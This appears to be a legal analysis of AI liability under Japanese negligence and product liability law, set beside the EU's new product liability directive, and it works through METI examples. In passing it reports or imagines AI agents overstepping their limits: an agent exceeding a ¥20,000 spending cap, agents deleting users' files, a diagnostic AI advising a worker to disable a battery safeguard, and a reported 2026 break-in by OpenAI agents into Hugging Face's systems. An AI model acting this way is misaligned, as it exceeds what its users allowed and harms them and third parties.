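The combined process is by far the safest. It misses 42 fewer blades than people alone, even though people look at only one bag in 20. But nobody looked at five of the eight bags that still contain a blade. Buyers of those five bags cannot blame an inattentive inspector, and if the firm built and ran the process well, they cannot blame the firm either. The AI greatly reduces the number of victims, but the remaining victims may find it harder to show that anyone was negligent.

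Even a careless firm could escape liability, because a victim must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose the firm left out the human check to save money, and 20 blades got through instead of eight. The check would have prevented 12 of the 20 injuries, but nobody can tell which 12. Each victim can show only a 60% chance that the check would have prevented their injury, and Japanese courts normally require a high probability.

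METI's October minutes record this problem and a possible answer, awarding damages in proportion to the probability. Each of the 20 victims would then receive 60% of their loss. The result could be fairer if the firm had stored the AI's confidence score for each bag, because a court could then see which 15 bags a person should have checked. The buyers of those bags would get 80%, because people find 12 in 15 of these blades, and the other five victims would get nothing. The firm would pay the same total in both cases if the injuries were equally serious. Japanese law has no general rule of this kind, and the member who raised the idea presented it as an option for the future.

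### METI's guidance on AI agents

The METI Guidance has one example of an AI agent, the customer service agent that wrongly told someone that an online course qualified for a public subsidy. METI works out what would follow if this agent were assistive and if it were substitutive, but does not decide which it is.

The agent might be substitutive because it greatly shortens waiting times and answers questions at night and on holidays, which the company could hardly do with staff alone. But at the January meeting, a member of the study group saw no strong need to leave the decision to an AI in this case and suggested an example with more demanding work. A company could instead let the agent answer simple questions at night and have an employee answer questions about subsidies the next morning.

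The agent would also have to meet the stricter standard that METI applies to important information for consumers. A court would ask whether the developer had designed the agent to answer this question correctly and, if so, what unusual chain of events led to the error. The company might have to use the agent's mistakes to improve the system, in addition to passing difficult questions to a person and warning customers about errors.

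If the agent is assistive, the company should use it only to support its employees' own judgment. An employee who passed on the wrong answer without proper checking may have been negligent, and the company would be liable as the employer. The company may also be at fault if it had too few people to check the answers. A company whose agent is not accurate enough therefore has to pay people to check its answers before they reach customers, an expense it probably bought the agent to avoid.

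The developer's duties vary in the same way. For a substitutive agent, the developer must make sure the agent handles outside information and tools properly, and must explain where a person should be involved. For an assistive agent, a clear explanation is usually enough, as with other assistive AI, unless the agent tends to behave unexpectedly in ways the company cannot easily control.

METI considers it too early to set out liability for agents case by case, because methods for assessing their risks are still changing quickly and depend heavily on the technology and its use. It gives no accuracy figure and does not say how many errors should make a company withdraw an agent. The example also concerns an agent that only gives information. A panel member asked for more on the risks of agents that take action through other systems. The final text mentions such tools but does not work through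 a case in which an agent pays the wrong person or deletes a stranger's data.

Shirane and Yasuda, lawyers who advise companies, think that some agents may not fit neatly into either category, and that companies will have to wait for court decisions to learn how much care they owe. PwC Legal Japan's *AIエージェント利用者に求められるAIガバナンス* (2026) recommends regular reviews of an agent's activity logs and immediate reports of abnormal actions, two measures from the latest AI Guidelines for Business. But the firm's lawyers do not think following those guidelines is enough, since the outcome of a dispute would depend on tort law and on what the company could prove in court.

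### One standard for many tasks

The comparison with a reasonable person works well for the AI that checks handbags, because it has one task, it is clear what counts as an error, and the firm can measure accuracy by hiding blades in test bags. But a general agent may answer a complaint, change a delivery address and refund a payment within a few minutes. These tasks don't match any single job, and the agent may be much better than an employee at one of them and much worse at another.

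An AI agent can be more accurate than employees on average but much less accurate on some subjects. Suppose a customer service agent answers 10,000 questions, of which 9,900 are routine and 100 concern subsidies. It gets one in 1,000 routine questions wrong, but one in ten of those about subsidies. That makes about 20 errors, or an overall accuracy of 99.8%. Employees who get one in 200 questions wrong, whatever the subject, are 99.5% accurate. But a customer who asks the agent about a subsidy is 20 times as likely to get a wrong answer as one who asks an employee.

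Applying METI's conditions to each type of task would make more sense. The agent would be substitutive for opening hours and assistive for subsidies, and the company would have to keep the two types of task separate. This fits METI's view that AI is currently more likely to be good enough when it replaces part of a person's work, or works in a restricted setting, than when it handles a whole process. It would also give companies a practical reason to limit what their agents may do.

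Agents are also difficult to test because they work in several steps and choose many of the steps themselves. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). An agent that corrects its own mistakes will do better, but one that builds on an early mistake may do more harm than a single wrong answer would. Testing individual steps is therefore a poor way to measure the agent's accuracy. The company has to test complete tasks, including the strange requests that real customers make, though it can never test them all.

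### When everyone was careful

METI's analogy helps show where to look for carelessness. If no person made the decision, it makes sense to examine the people who chose, set up and monitored the system. But the cash machine judgments also decided who bears the loss when no carelessness is found, and the analogy is much weaker on that question.

The cash machine worked as designed, paying whoever had the genuine card and the correct PIN, and the loss was caused by a thief. The inspection AI failed at the task the firm used it for, with no thief to blame. The depositor had also chosen the bank, benefited from its machines and had some control over the card and PIN. The consumer with the handbag had probably never heard of the inspection firm and could not protect herself from its mistakes.

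The rule did not last even for bank customers. A 2005 law makes banks reimburse individuals for most withdrawals with forged or stolen cards, even if the bank was careful, though careless customers can lose some or all of this protection. If Japan's lawmakers found the old rule too harsh for customers who had agreed to a bank's terms, it is difficult to justify applying it to strangers who never agreed to any.

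Some victims of a careful company would still be compensated. The manufacturer's liability protects the buyer of the handbag as long as the manufacturer can pay. The customer who relied on the wrong answer about the subsidy may be able to cancel the course under the Consumer Contract Act, even if no one was negligent. The gap is widest for people who bought nothing and were harmed by software with no physical product involved, because they can usually claim only under negligence law.

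The study group heard the argument for closing this gap. At the January 2026 meeting, a member said there was room to hold the user of a substitutive AI liable for a wrong answer even if the user had taken every possible care. In December 2025, a member had gone further in a discussion of tenant screening, saying that anyone who uses the results of an opaque system as they are should arguably accept responsibility for what happens inside it, according to METI's minutes. The member left open whether courts could impose this responsibility under present law or would need a new one.

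Good arguments support this view. The company chose to replace its staff with an AI and keeps the savings. Like the provider of a booking agent, it can test the system and spread the cost of accidents, while the victim can do neither. And a company that pays for every error has a reason to prevent even those that a court would never have called negligent.

### Whether stricter liability would deter useful AI

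Other members worried about the effect on companies. METI's minutes of August 2025 include the opinion that developers may hold back unless they are protected from liability once their AI reaches a certain level of performance. A member also feared that requiring people to recheck everything would slow the spread of AI that is already as accurate as people. METI's secretariat summarised the concern that users might lose their incentive to adopt AI if they were responsible for every final decision. In December, a member warned that liability for every rare malfunction would discourage the development of robots, even if they were safe over the long run.

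This also matters for victims, because in the illustration above, a factory that gives up the combined process and returns to human inspection lets 50 blades through instead of eight. A rule that fully compensated eight people but led to 42 more injuries would not be worth adopting.

Whether it would have that effect depends largely on how the law treats the alternative. Suppose each missed blade injures one person and causes a loss of ¥1 million. If the inspection firm had to pay for every injury, the combined process would cost it ¥8 million in damages, or ¥8 per bag, while human inspection would cost it ¥50 per bag. The firm would then have a strong reason to use the AI.

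The incentive changes if the strict rule applies only to AI. Victims of human inspection would still have to prove negligence, and perhaps only five of the 50 could do so. Human inspection would then cost the firm ¥5 per bag in damages, and the much safer combined process would cost ¥8. The AI might still be worth using because it halves the inspection time, but the firm would pay ¥3 more per bag in damages for using the safer method. The worry about deterrence is therefore strongest when a special rule for AI covers work that people now do under ordinary negligence law.

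It is weaker where an AI does something that people could not do at all, or where the harm is rare and easy to price. It is also weaker for general agents, whose users often cannot show that the agent is safer than a person. METI's conditions already partly address these agents. A company that cannot show its agent to be as accurate as a reasonable person does not qualify for the more favourable treatment, and letting the agent act unchecked anyway may itself be negligent.

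## A robot that injures someone

When a machine causes the harm, the victim may be able to claim under the Product Liability Act, which requires proof of a defect but not of negligence. Japan passed the Act because people had come to depend on manufacturers for the safety of mass-produced goods, and the older rules no longer protected victims well enough, according to research slides from 内閣府 (2025). The METI Guidance applies the Act to a self-driving cart in a warehouse.

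The cart weighs 300 kg, carries up to 500 kg and moves at up to 1.2 metres per second, about walking speed. A logistics company assesses the risks, buys several carts and lets them work alongside its staff. The carts move the pallets while people do the finer work, and at night they keep the warehouse running with very few staff. After a long period without accidents, one of the carts hits an employee.

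The employee can claim against the manufacturer under the Act and against the employer, which has a duty to keep its workers safe. After forklift accidents, Japanese lawyers usually try to show that the driver was negligent and hold the employer liable for it. The cart has no driver, so a claim against the employer has to concern how the employer organised the work. Workers' accident insurance covers some losses, such as medical bills, regardless of these claims.

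### The elements of a claim

The Act allows claims only against manufacturers, a term that includes importers and companies that put their own name on a product. An employee hurt by a foreign robot can therefore claim from the Japanese importer. The product must be a movable thing that someone has made or processed. A robot qualifies, together with its software. Electricity and unprocessed farm produce do not, according to slides from 内閣府 (2025) comparing Japanese and European law.

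The manufacturer must also have delivered the product, which means handing it over voluntarily. If a prototype ran over a visitor at the manufacturer's test site, the visitor would have to prove negligence, because the manufacturer had not delivered the prototype.

The product must have a defect, and there must be harm to someone's life, body or property. A broken leg or burnt cargo qualifies, but an unwanted hotel bill probably does not. The defect must also have caused the harm, meaning that the accident would not have happened without the defect and that harm of this kind is a normal consequence of such a defect. This requirement might not be met if the employee did something extraordinary, such as climbing onto a moving cart.

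For a warehouse robot, most of these elements are easy to prove. The difficult one is the defect.

### Three collisions

METI considers three versions of the collision. In one, the employee walks into the cart's path from the right. The cart has a protective stop. Its software calculates the cart's stopping distance, and the cart brakes when a sensor detects someone within that distance. Under certain conditions, a bug makes the calculated distance too short.

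METI gives no figures, but the basic formula shows how such a bug could work:

Stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the system takes 0.3 seconds to react and a fully loaded cart slows by 1 m/s every second. At 1.2 m/s, the cart needs 0.36 + 0.72 = 1.08 metres to stop. If the software wrongly uses the deceleration of an empty cart, say 2 m/s every second, it calculates only 0.72 metres. The cart then starts to react 36 cm too late and hits a person standing in its path at about 0.85 m/s.

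The manufacturer is very likely liable for this accident. Without the bug, the cart would have stopped in time, and the stop function is so basic that the employer could hardly have planned for its failure. For the same reason, METI does not think the employer breached its duty to the employee.

In another version, dirt on the cart has made its sensors less sensitive, and it detects a worker in its path too late. The manufacturer had explained this risk and how to clean the cart, but the employer neglected the maintenance. The employer may well be liable. The manufacturer does not have to prevent every accident that follows from ignoring its instructions, but it could have foreseen that some customers would neglect the cleaning. METI therefore considers whether the cart had a safeguard, such as a warning when the sensors deteriorate. If it did, a court is unlikely to find a defect.

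The last collision involves a stepladder. The cart also has a camera and an image-recognition AI, which make it slow down early when people approach from the side. An employee dealing with an unexpected problem carries a large stepladder sideways on one shoulder, and the AI does not recognise the shape as a person. The employee then suddenly steps in front of the cart, and the protective stop works, but too late to prevent the collision.

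The manufacturer can be liable without negligence, but it probably isn't liable here. It had told the employer that the AI was less accurate with unusual silhouettes, and it had included the protective stop in case the AI missed someone. The employer may be liable because it could have kept awkward loads away from the carts or switched the carts off while staff dealt with the problem. But if a court found the employer's precautions reasonable, the employee would have only the accident insurance.

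In all three cases, the employee's own carelessness can reduce the damages, for instance if they ignored the employer's safety procedures.

### Judging behaviour that nobody programmed

Lawyers usually distinguish between manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a difference between a particular item and its design, which rarely happens with software because every copy is the same. Disputes about a robot's behaviour are therefore mostly about its design. The design is hard to judge because the robot is supposed to adapt to its surroundings, so there may be no specification of what it should have done at a particular moment.

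METI borrows two possible tests from the debate about self-driving cars. The first is whether the robot is safer overall than people doing the same work, based on accident rates. The second is whether a competent human driver would have avoided the particular accident. The two tests can give different results. In the software bug case, the warehouse may have had fewer accidents since the carts arrived, but a forklift driver would probably have seen the employee walking slowly into the vehicle's path and stopped. In the stepladder case, a forklift driver would probably have hit the employee too.

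Accident rates are hard to use because serious accidents are rare. Suppose forklifts in this warehouse injured someone on average once every 50,000 hours, and the new carts together run for 50,000 hours a year. Even if the carts were as dangerous as the forklifts, they would have a 37% chance of injuring no one in their first year (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37). It would take three years without an injury to bring that chance down to 5%. By then, several software updates might have changed how the carts behave, so the early data would be of little use in judging the current version.

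Comparing a cart with a forklift also has problems, because the two machines work differently. For the cart with dirty sensors, METI suggests imagining a forklift with a dirty windscreen, but admits that this is not much help.

METI therefore treats both tests as evidence and gives more weight to whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident. A court would consider what that design would have cost, how useful the robot would still have been, and what the user could have done to avoid the accident. Extra sensors may prevent some collisions, but they make a cart useless if they stop it all the time. METI would also respect a design that the manufacturer and the buyer agreed on after the buyer's risk assessment, and would not expect a much more expensive one. This is reasonable between the two companies, but it is harder to justify to an injured employee, who had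 no say in how much the companies spent on safety.

Complex software always contains bugs, so a bug is not necessarily a defect. The clearest defect is a bug that disables an important safety function. An image-recognition AI that fails to recognise a person carrying a stepladder may not have a bug, because no developer can guarantee that it will recognise everything it should. METI would look at whether the manufacturer made the AI as accurate as reasonably possible, tested it in realistic conditions and gave the cart a second safety system.

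These considerations are close to those in a negligence case. Takashi Ito, a lawyer who represents consumers, sees a similar tendency across product liability cases. According to the minutes from 消費者委員会 (2026), he told the Consumer Commission on 29 June 2026 that the Supreme Court had judged the warnings for the cancer drug Iressa by the dangers that were foreseeable. He considered this simply a negligence test, contrary to the purpose of the Act. If courts judge AI in the same way, the Act will help victims less than its wording suggests.

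Technical standards can make it easier to decide whether a product is defective. In 2007, a court held that a child seat that met the Japanese Industrial Standards could normally be presumed to restrain a child safely. Another court held the same year that failing to meet such a standard was not in itself a defect. Standards for driverless industrial carts cover matters such as sensors, speed control and emergency stops. Meeting them would be strong evidence for the manufacturer, but a court would still have to consider the particular accident.

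METI's analysis applies to closed sites where the employer controls the layout and trains the staff. A delivery robot on a pavement operates around children and elderly people who have had no training, and its owner may not maintain it properly. Its manufacturer would have to allow for more mistakes by other people, so a design that is good enough for a warehouse might be defective in the street.

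### Software updates after delivery

Suppose the cart had no bug when the manufacturer delivered it, but a later update introduced the one that shortens the stopping distance. The collision and injury are the same, but the legal position is less certain because courts decide whether a product was defective by looking at its condition on delivery.

The employee can still claim for negligence under Article 709 of the Civil Code. METI's study group disagreed about whether the employee could also use the Product Liability Act. On the narrower view, the Act covers a bad update only if the cart already had a problem on delivery that made an update necessary. So the manufacturer would be liable if it tried to repair a braking fault and made it worse, but not if the braking had been fine and the update was only supposed to make the cart faster.

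Under the broader view, a court can consider every update made before the accident if the manufacturer sold the product intending to update it. The manufacturer controls the updates, and each one in effect delivers the robot's controls again. Someone in the study group went further and suggested treating delivery as continuous for as long as the robot is in use.

The narrower view better fits the usual meaning of delivery in the Civil Code, but it makes the employee's rights depend on why the manufacturer issued the update, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the cart was. The broader view gives a more sensible result, though it stretches the wording. Claims under the Act normally expire ten years after delivery, so under the broader view a manufacturer that kept updating a robot might never reach the end of that period.

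#### The defence based on scientific knowledge

Under Article 4 of the Act, a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have recognised the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time of delivery. The standard is the knowledge available in society as a whole, so a manufacturer cannot use its own ignorance as an excuse. According to METI, no Japanese court has yet accepted this defence, but the first successful case might involve AI because its behaviour is so uncertain.

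The defence might apply if researchers discovered a completely new kind of failure years after the sale, but it would not cover every strange mistake by an AI. In the stepladder case, the manufacturer knew that the AI had trouble with unusual silhouettes and had warned the employer about it. The manufacturer could argue that its design was reasonable, but not that the weakness was unknowable.

Kuroki, the deputy chair of the Consumer Commission, asked which year's knowledge counts when a product is updated after delivery. The question went to Ando, a product liability consultant at SOMPO Risk Management, which belongs to an insurance group. Ando's only solution was to follow the European Union, which also makes manufacturers responsible for updates. If only knowledge at the date of delivery counted, a manufacturer that sold a robot in 2026 could defend itself after an accident in 2032 by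 pointing to what was not known in 2026, even if it had updated the robot every month since.

Treating delivery as continuous would avoid this. The manufacturer would be liable without proof of negligence if the robots proved statistically unsafe and it did not update them. It could use the defence if it had kept the software up to date and nobody could yet have known of the danger.

### Liability to the company that uses the robot

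In METI's last case, the logistics company itself makes the claim. The cart has an AI that diagnoses faults and displays advice on a touchscreen. The battery overheats, and the cart issues an alarm warning that the battery must not be charged. The AI attributes the alarm to a temporary problem with the temperature sensor and recommends switching off the safeguard that prevents charging. A worker does so, the battery catches fire, and the fire spreads to the company's cargo.

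The company can claim for the cargo under the Act, which also protects businesses' property. The European Union's old directive covered only property for private use, as Japan's Cabinet Office noted. If the fire had destroyed only the cart, the Act would not apply, and the company would have to rely mainly on its contract with the manufacturer.

If the AI is substitutive, meaning that the company may rely on its diagnosis, METI compares it with an ordinary technician. No sensible technician would tell a worker to turn off the safeguard on an overheating battery, so the AI is probably defective. If the AI is assistive and the manufacturer explained that someone had to check its advice, the wrong diagnosis alone would probably not be a defect. In either case, the rest of the design may be defective because the cart let an ordinary worker switch off the safeguard. A simple access restriction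 could have prevented the fire even if the AI had given the same bad advice.

The company may not recover its whole loss. A court can reduce the damages if the company did not teach its staff to question dangerous advice, and possibly if the worker was careless. METI also assumes that the two companies had no agreement about liability. In practice, a sales contract may well limit what the manufacturer owes its customer, but it cannot take away the rights of an injured employee who never signed it.

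### The same model inside a robot and online

METI thinks the Act can apply even if the diagnostic AI runs on a distant server, because the manufacturer supplies the AI as part of the cart and shows its advice on the cart's screen. An error by the AI can then be a defect in the cart.

Suppose the AI's developer also sells the same model as a separate online service. At another warehouse, a worker with an overheating battery opens the service on a laptop, receives the same advice and starts a similar fire by following it. The developer supplied no movable thing, so it is not liable under the Act.

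| How the company gets the AI | Does the Act apply? | Main claim for the burnt cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in the cart | Yes | Against the cart's manufacturer, without proving negligence |
| On a server, as part of the cart's functions | Probably | Against the cart's manufacturer, without proving negligence |
| As a separate online service | No | Against the service's developer, for breach of contract or negligence |

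The second warehouse company would first look at its contract with the developer, which may contain few guarantees and limit the damages. The company could also claim for negligence under Article 709, as could a neighbour whose building burned down. Either would have to show that the developer should have foreseen such advice and done more to prevent it. If the developer had told users to have a technician check every answer, it could argue that the worker's decision caused the fire.

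If a developer licenses its model to a robot manufacturer, an injured person can use the Act against the manufacturer, but normally not against the developer, which made only software. The manufacturer may then try to recover its loss from the developer under their contract. If the developer had built the whole touchscreen with the AI in it, the screen would be a movable thing and the developer could be liable as its manufacturer. The developer would have a defence if the defect arose only because it followed the robot manufacturer's design instructions and it was not negligent in doing so.

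This boundary has some logic, because a robot can run someone over by itself, while advice on a laptop usually does harm only if a person follows it. But that reasoning fails when separately sold software controls a machine directly. If another company's online service steered the carts and sent one into an employee, the cart's manufacturer could argue that the cart had worked perfectly and followed a bad instruction. The employee might then have no claim under the Act against either company, even though no person had decided to drive into them.

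### Whether to widen the Act

The Diet has amended the Act only once, to change its time limits. Campaigners in the PL Ombudsman Conference proposed wider amendments in 2015. Yamada, Komori and colleagues (2026) write in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that AI and the European reform have made the debate livelier than ever. They count software, online marketplaces and liability after a sale among its most important issues.

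The Consumer Affairs Agency has so far done research on the Act. It publishes information on lawsuits, and since the 2024 financial year it has interviewed academics, lawyers, insurers and the centres that handle product complaints. It commissioned a survey of European law in 2025 and planned one of American law for 2026. The head of its consumer safety division explained this work to the Consumer Commission on 22 June 2026, according to the commission's minutes (消費者委員会, 2026). Asked what would follow, the division head said only that the government's five-year consumer plan called for research, and that the agency wanted to see how the new European rules worked in practice.

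Osawa, a member of the commission, feared a large gap between Japanese and European law and wanted the agency to move sooner. Kano, the chair, doubted that five years of research alone would be enough when consumers' circumstances were changing so fast.

#### What consumer advocates want

Ito's evidence suggests that bringing software under the Act would help victims less than one might expect. He receives several enquiries a month about product liability, but very few lead to a lawsuit. Even a famous victory, over a mobile phone that burned its owner, took eight and a half years from the injury to the final result. The court awarded about ¥2.2 million, of which ¥1.7 million was for investigation and legal fees. The owner had spent more than that on fees, so the shortfall had to come out of the remaining ¥500,000 for the injury.

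Ito also complained that some manufacturers take a product away for examination and never return it. He wanted victims to be able to attend destructive tests and see the full results. Similar protections would be useful for robots, because manufacturers could otherwise overwrite the faulty software with the next update.

But the Act can prevent accidents even if few people sue. Ando said that after a court found one product's warnings inadequate, a competitor of the manufacturer asked his firm to review the competitor's own warnings, although they were already good. Osawa said more generally that manufacturers have a reason to make products safer when they know who will be liable. Developers of online AI services do not have this particular reason, since the Act does not apply to them.

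#### What businesses fear

When Japan was preparing the Act in the 1990s, opponents predicted a great many absurd lawsuits. Kuroki recalled their favourite story, about an American who had supposedly won damages after putting a wet cat in a microwave. Ando did not think the prediction had come true. He mentioned someone who sued over a tooth broken on a hard ice cream and lost, and said that companies usually try to settle reasonable complaints before they reach court.

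He himself thought a revision deserves discussion. Software and AI are replacing hardware as the core of many products, and companies that sell in Europe already have to prepare for the wider rules there. Different rules in each country also make it harder for them to run a single safety policy. But he left open whether software developers should be liable without negligence.

The stronger arguments against extending the Act to standalone software are that software always has bugs, that developers often cannot know what customers will use it for, and that a small developer might not survive the claims after one faulty update. These are reasons to define defects carefully and perhaps to require insurance, but they apply just as much to the software in a robot, which the Act already covers. None of the speakers invited to the commission's two June meetings came from a software company, so the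 companies most affected by a change have yet to put their case there.

The Panel's November 2026 paper lists the Act as a topic, as 日本時事新聞 reported, but proposes no amendment. The Panel could recommend a broader reading of the Act for robots that receive updates, since the wording leaves some room for it. An online service is not a movable thing on any reading, so the Diet would have to change the law to bring it under the Act.

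## The European Union's rule that software is a product

The European Union has already made the change that Japan would need to bring online AI services under its Product Liability Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and defines software as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer and is liable for defects without proof of negligence.

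EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive's rules into their own law, and the rules cover products that companies put on the market from that date. The text as first published started a day later, and the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives that later date. Because the old directive covers only products put on the market before 9 December, neither directive would have covered products launched on that day, so the EU issued a correction.

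Many states will probably miss the deadline. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too, passing a law in October that takes effect on 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). In a state that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot sue a company under the directive alone and has to rely on the old national law.

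### An online service that steers a warehouse cart

Suppose a European warehouse buys carts from one manufacturer and steers them with another company's online service. A faulty model in the service causes a cart to hit an employee and break her leg. In Japan, she might have no claim against either company under the Product Liability Act. Under the directive, she can claim against the service's developer, even though she has no contract with it and the software runs only on the developer's servers.

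Software connected to a product counts as one of its components, and the cart's manufacturer is liable to her for the service if it authorised the connection or presented the service as part of the cart. It is not liable merely for making the connection technically possible or recommending certain brands. If both companies are liable, she can demand the full amount from either. The developer must still pay in full even if the employer's carelessness contributed to the accident, but her own carelessness can reduce the sum.

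Neither company can limit these claims in its terms of use, and member states may not cap them by law. A limit like the one in the booking agent's terms would therefore have no effect on the injured employee's claim. The rule exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside business. If the developer had built its service on such a model, the developer, not the volunteers who wrote the model, would be liable for the model's defects.

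When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also allows claims against the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the goods. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name within a month its supplier or a liable company in the EU. These rules suit a robot better than an online service, which may reach its users without an importer or a warehouse. Japan would face the same difficulty with services from abroad.

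#### When the service only gives advice

The result is less certain if the service gives advice and a person acts on it, as when the worker switches off the safeguard on an overheating battery. The European Parliament and Council excluded information, including the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice about horseradish did not make a newspaper defective. A developer could argue that an AI's answer is information too.

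The argument is fairly weak for a diagnostic service. The newspaper printed the same words for everyone, but customers buy the service to work out an answer from the data on one battery, so a wrong diagnosis looks more like a malfunction than a misprint. The argument is stronger for the developer of a general chatbot that repeats a dangerous tip from a website. Telling users to check every answer would not be a complete defence, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

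### Updates and systems that go on learning

Japanese courts judge a product by its condition on delivery, so it is unclear whether a bad update counts as a defect. The directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates. The manufacturer is therefore liable for defects that its updates introduce, for defects that develop as the system learns, and for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. It is not liable if the owner neglected to install that update. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

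The defence based on scientific knowledge follows the same logic. To use it, the manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was within its control. A company that keeps updating a robot therefore cannot defend itself by showing only that the defect was undiscoverable when it sold the robot. This settles the question that Kuroki, the deputy chair of Japan's Consumer Commission, had raised.

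The directive also avoids the endless liability that might arise in Japan if every update counted as a new delivery. Claims expire after ten years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear, and only a substantial modification restarts the period, not an ordinary update. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger.

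This definition will matter for AI services already in use. A service launched in 2025 falls under the old rules, but after a substantial modification it counts as newly supplied, which should bring it under the new rules. Developers who replace the model behind a service every few months can expect disputes about which replacements were substantial.

### Evidence and presumptions

The injured employee still has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. But once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a video of the collision, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can also make the developer compile that evidence in a form she can understand. It must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. Trade secrecy does not generally excuse the developer from disclosing evidence, but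 the court can protect secrets by limiting who sees the documents or attends the hearing.

If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use. If a cart drives at full speed into someone in plain view, that may well be an obvious malfunction, in which case she would not need an expert to explain the model. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if defects of this kind typically cause such injuries.

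Another presumption applies when a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. With AI in mind, the European Parliament and Council require the claimant to argue that the difficulty exists, but not to explain how the system works.

Suppose experts see a 60% chance that the service, rather than a worn wheel, sent the cart into the employee. A Japanese court would normally find the causal link unproved, because it requires a high probability. A European court could presume the link unless the developer rebutted it. This is a large advantage for victims, but its extent depends on the vague words "excessive" and "likely". Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", and that courts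 may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

The presumption about safety rules also applies only where the law sets such rules, such as a requirement that a product be able to record its operation. Japan has few binding safety rules for AI, so copying this presumption alone would achieve little. It would be more useful if the law also required agents to keep the activity logs that the Panel's secretariat wants to examine. If a provider had no log, a court could then presume the defect that the log might have revealed.

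### The ¥50,000 earphones

These rules do not help C, whose agent spent ¥50,000 on earphones despite a ¥20,000 limit. The directive covers only three types of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property other than the defective product itself; and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work. The extra ¥30,000 is a purely financial loss, which the directive expressly excludes. Financial losses count only if they result from one of the three types of damage, such as income lost because of a broken leg.

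C would also have trouble proving a defect. The directive, like Japanese law, defines a defect as a lack of safety, and an agent that overspends is unreliable rather than unsafe. The directive also has no rule on whether C and the shop have a contract. Copying it into Japanese law would not change the result in the Panel's leading example, or in the case of the guest whose agent failed to cancel a hotel room.

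The table compares the two laws for some of the losses in these cases, assuming that the victim can prove a defect.

| Loss | Japan's Product Liability Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Employee injured by a robot's built-in software | Covered | Covered |
| Employee injured because a separate online service steered the cart | Not covered, as far as the service's developer is concerned | Covered |
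| Company's cargo burnt by a defective robot | Covered | Not covered |
| Private files destroyed by an online agent | Not covered | Covered, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Extra ¥30,000 for the earphones | Not covered | Not covered |
| ¥40,000 charge for the hotel room | Not covered | Not covered |

The owner of the burnt cargo is better off under Japan's Act than under the directive. The directive compensates only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for work, so if Japan copied its list of damage, companies would lose a claim they now have. The exclusion for data is broader, because it covers even files used partly for work. A freelance photographer whose agent deleted holiday pictures and client work from the same folder might recover nothing for the client work.

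### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for people who must prove negligence. It would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume the causal link, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. The proposal would have been most useful where the product directive gives no claim, such as when a biased screening system rejects a woman as a tenant, since discrimination alone does not count as damage under that directive.

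The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and published the formal withdrawal on 6 October. It foresaw no agreement and left open whether it would try again, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The February announcement came soon after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have played a part, but the proposal was already in trouble. The Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

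IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries. This objection is reasonable, since the directive built on 27 national laws of negligence, but withdrawing it did not make those laws any more alike. The law firm Wiggin reported that Axel Voss, the MEP who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing "legal uncertainty" and an approach that helps only big technology companies.

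The dispute returned to the Parliament on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant. He said the EU's AI Act and the product directive already cover parts of the problem. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, called the AI Act a full rulebook and opposed more regulation. Earlier that month, Virkkunen had also said the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

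Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, replied in an interview that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. He is right that the Act cannot replace a liability rule. Socialist and Green members want the Commission to legislate again, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a case from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The product directive would not compensate Hugging Face for such a break-in, because it does not cover companies' losses.

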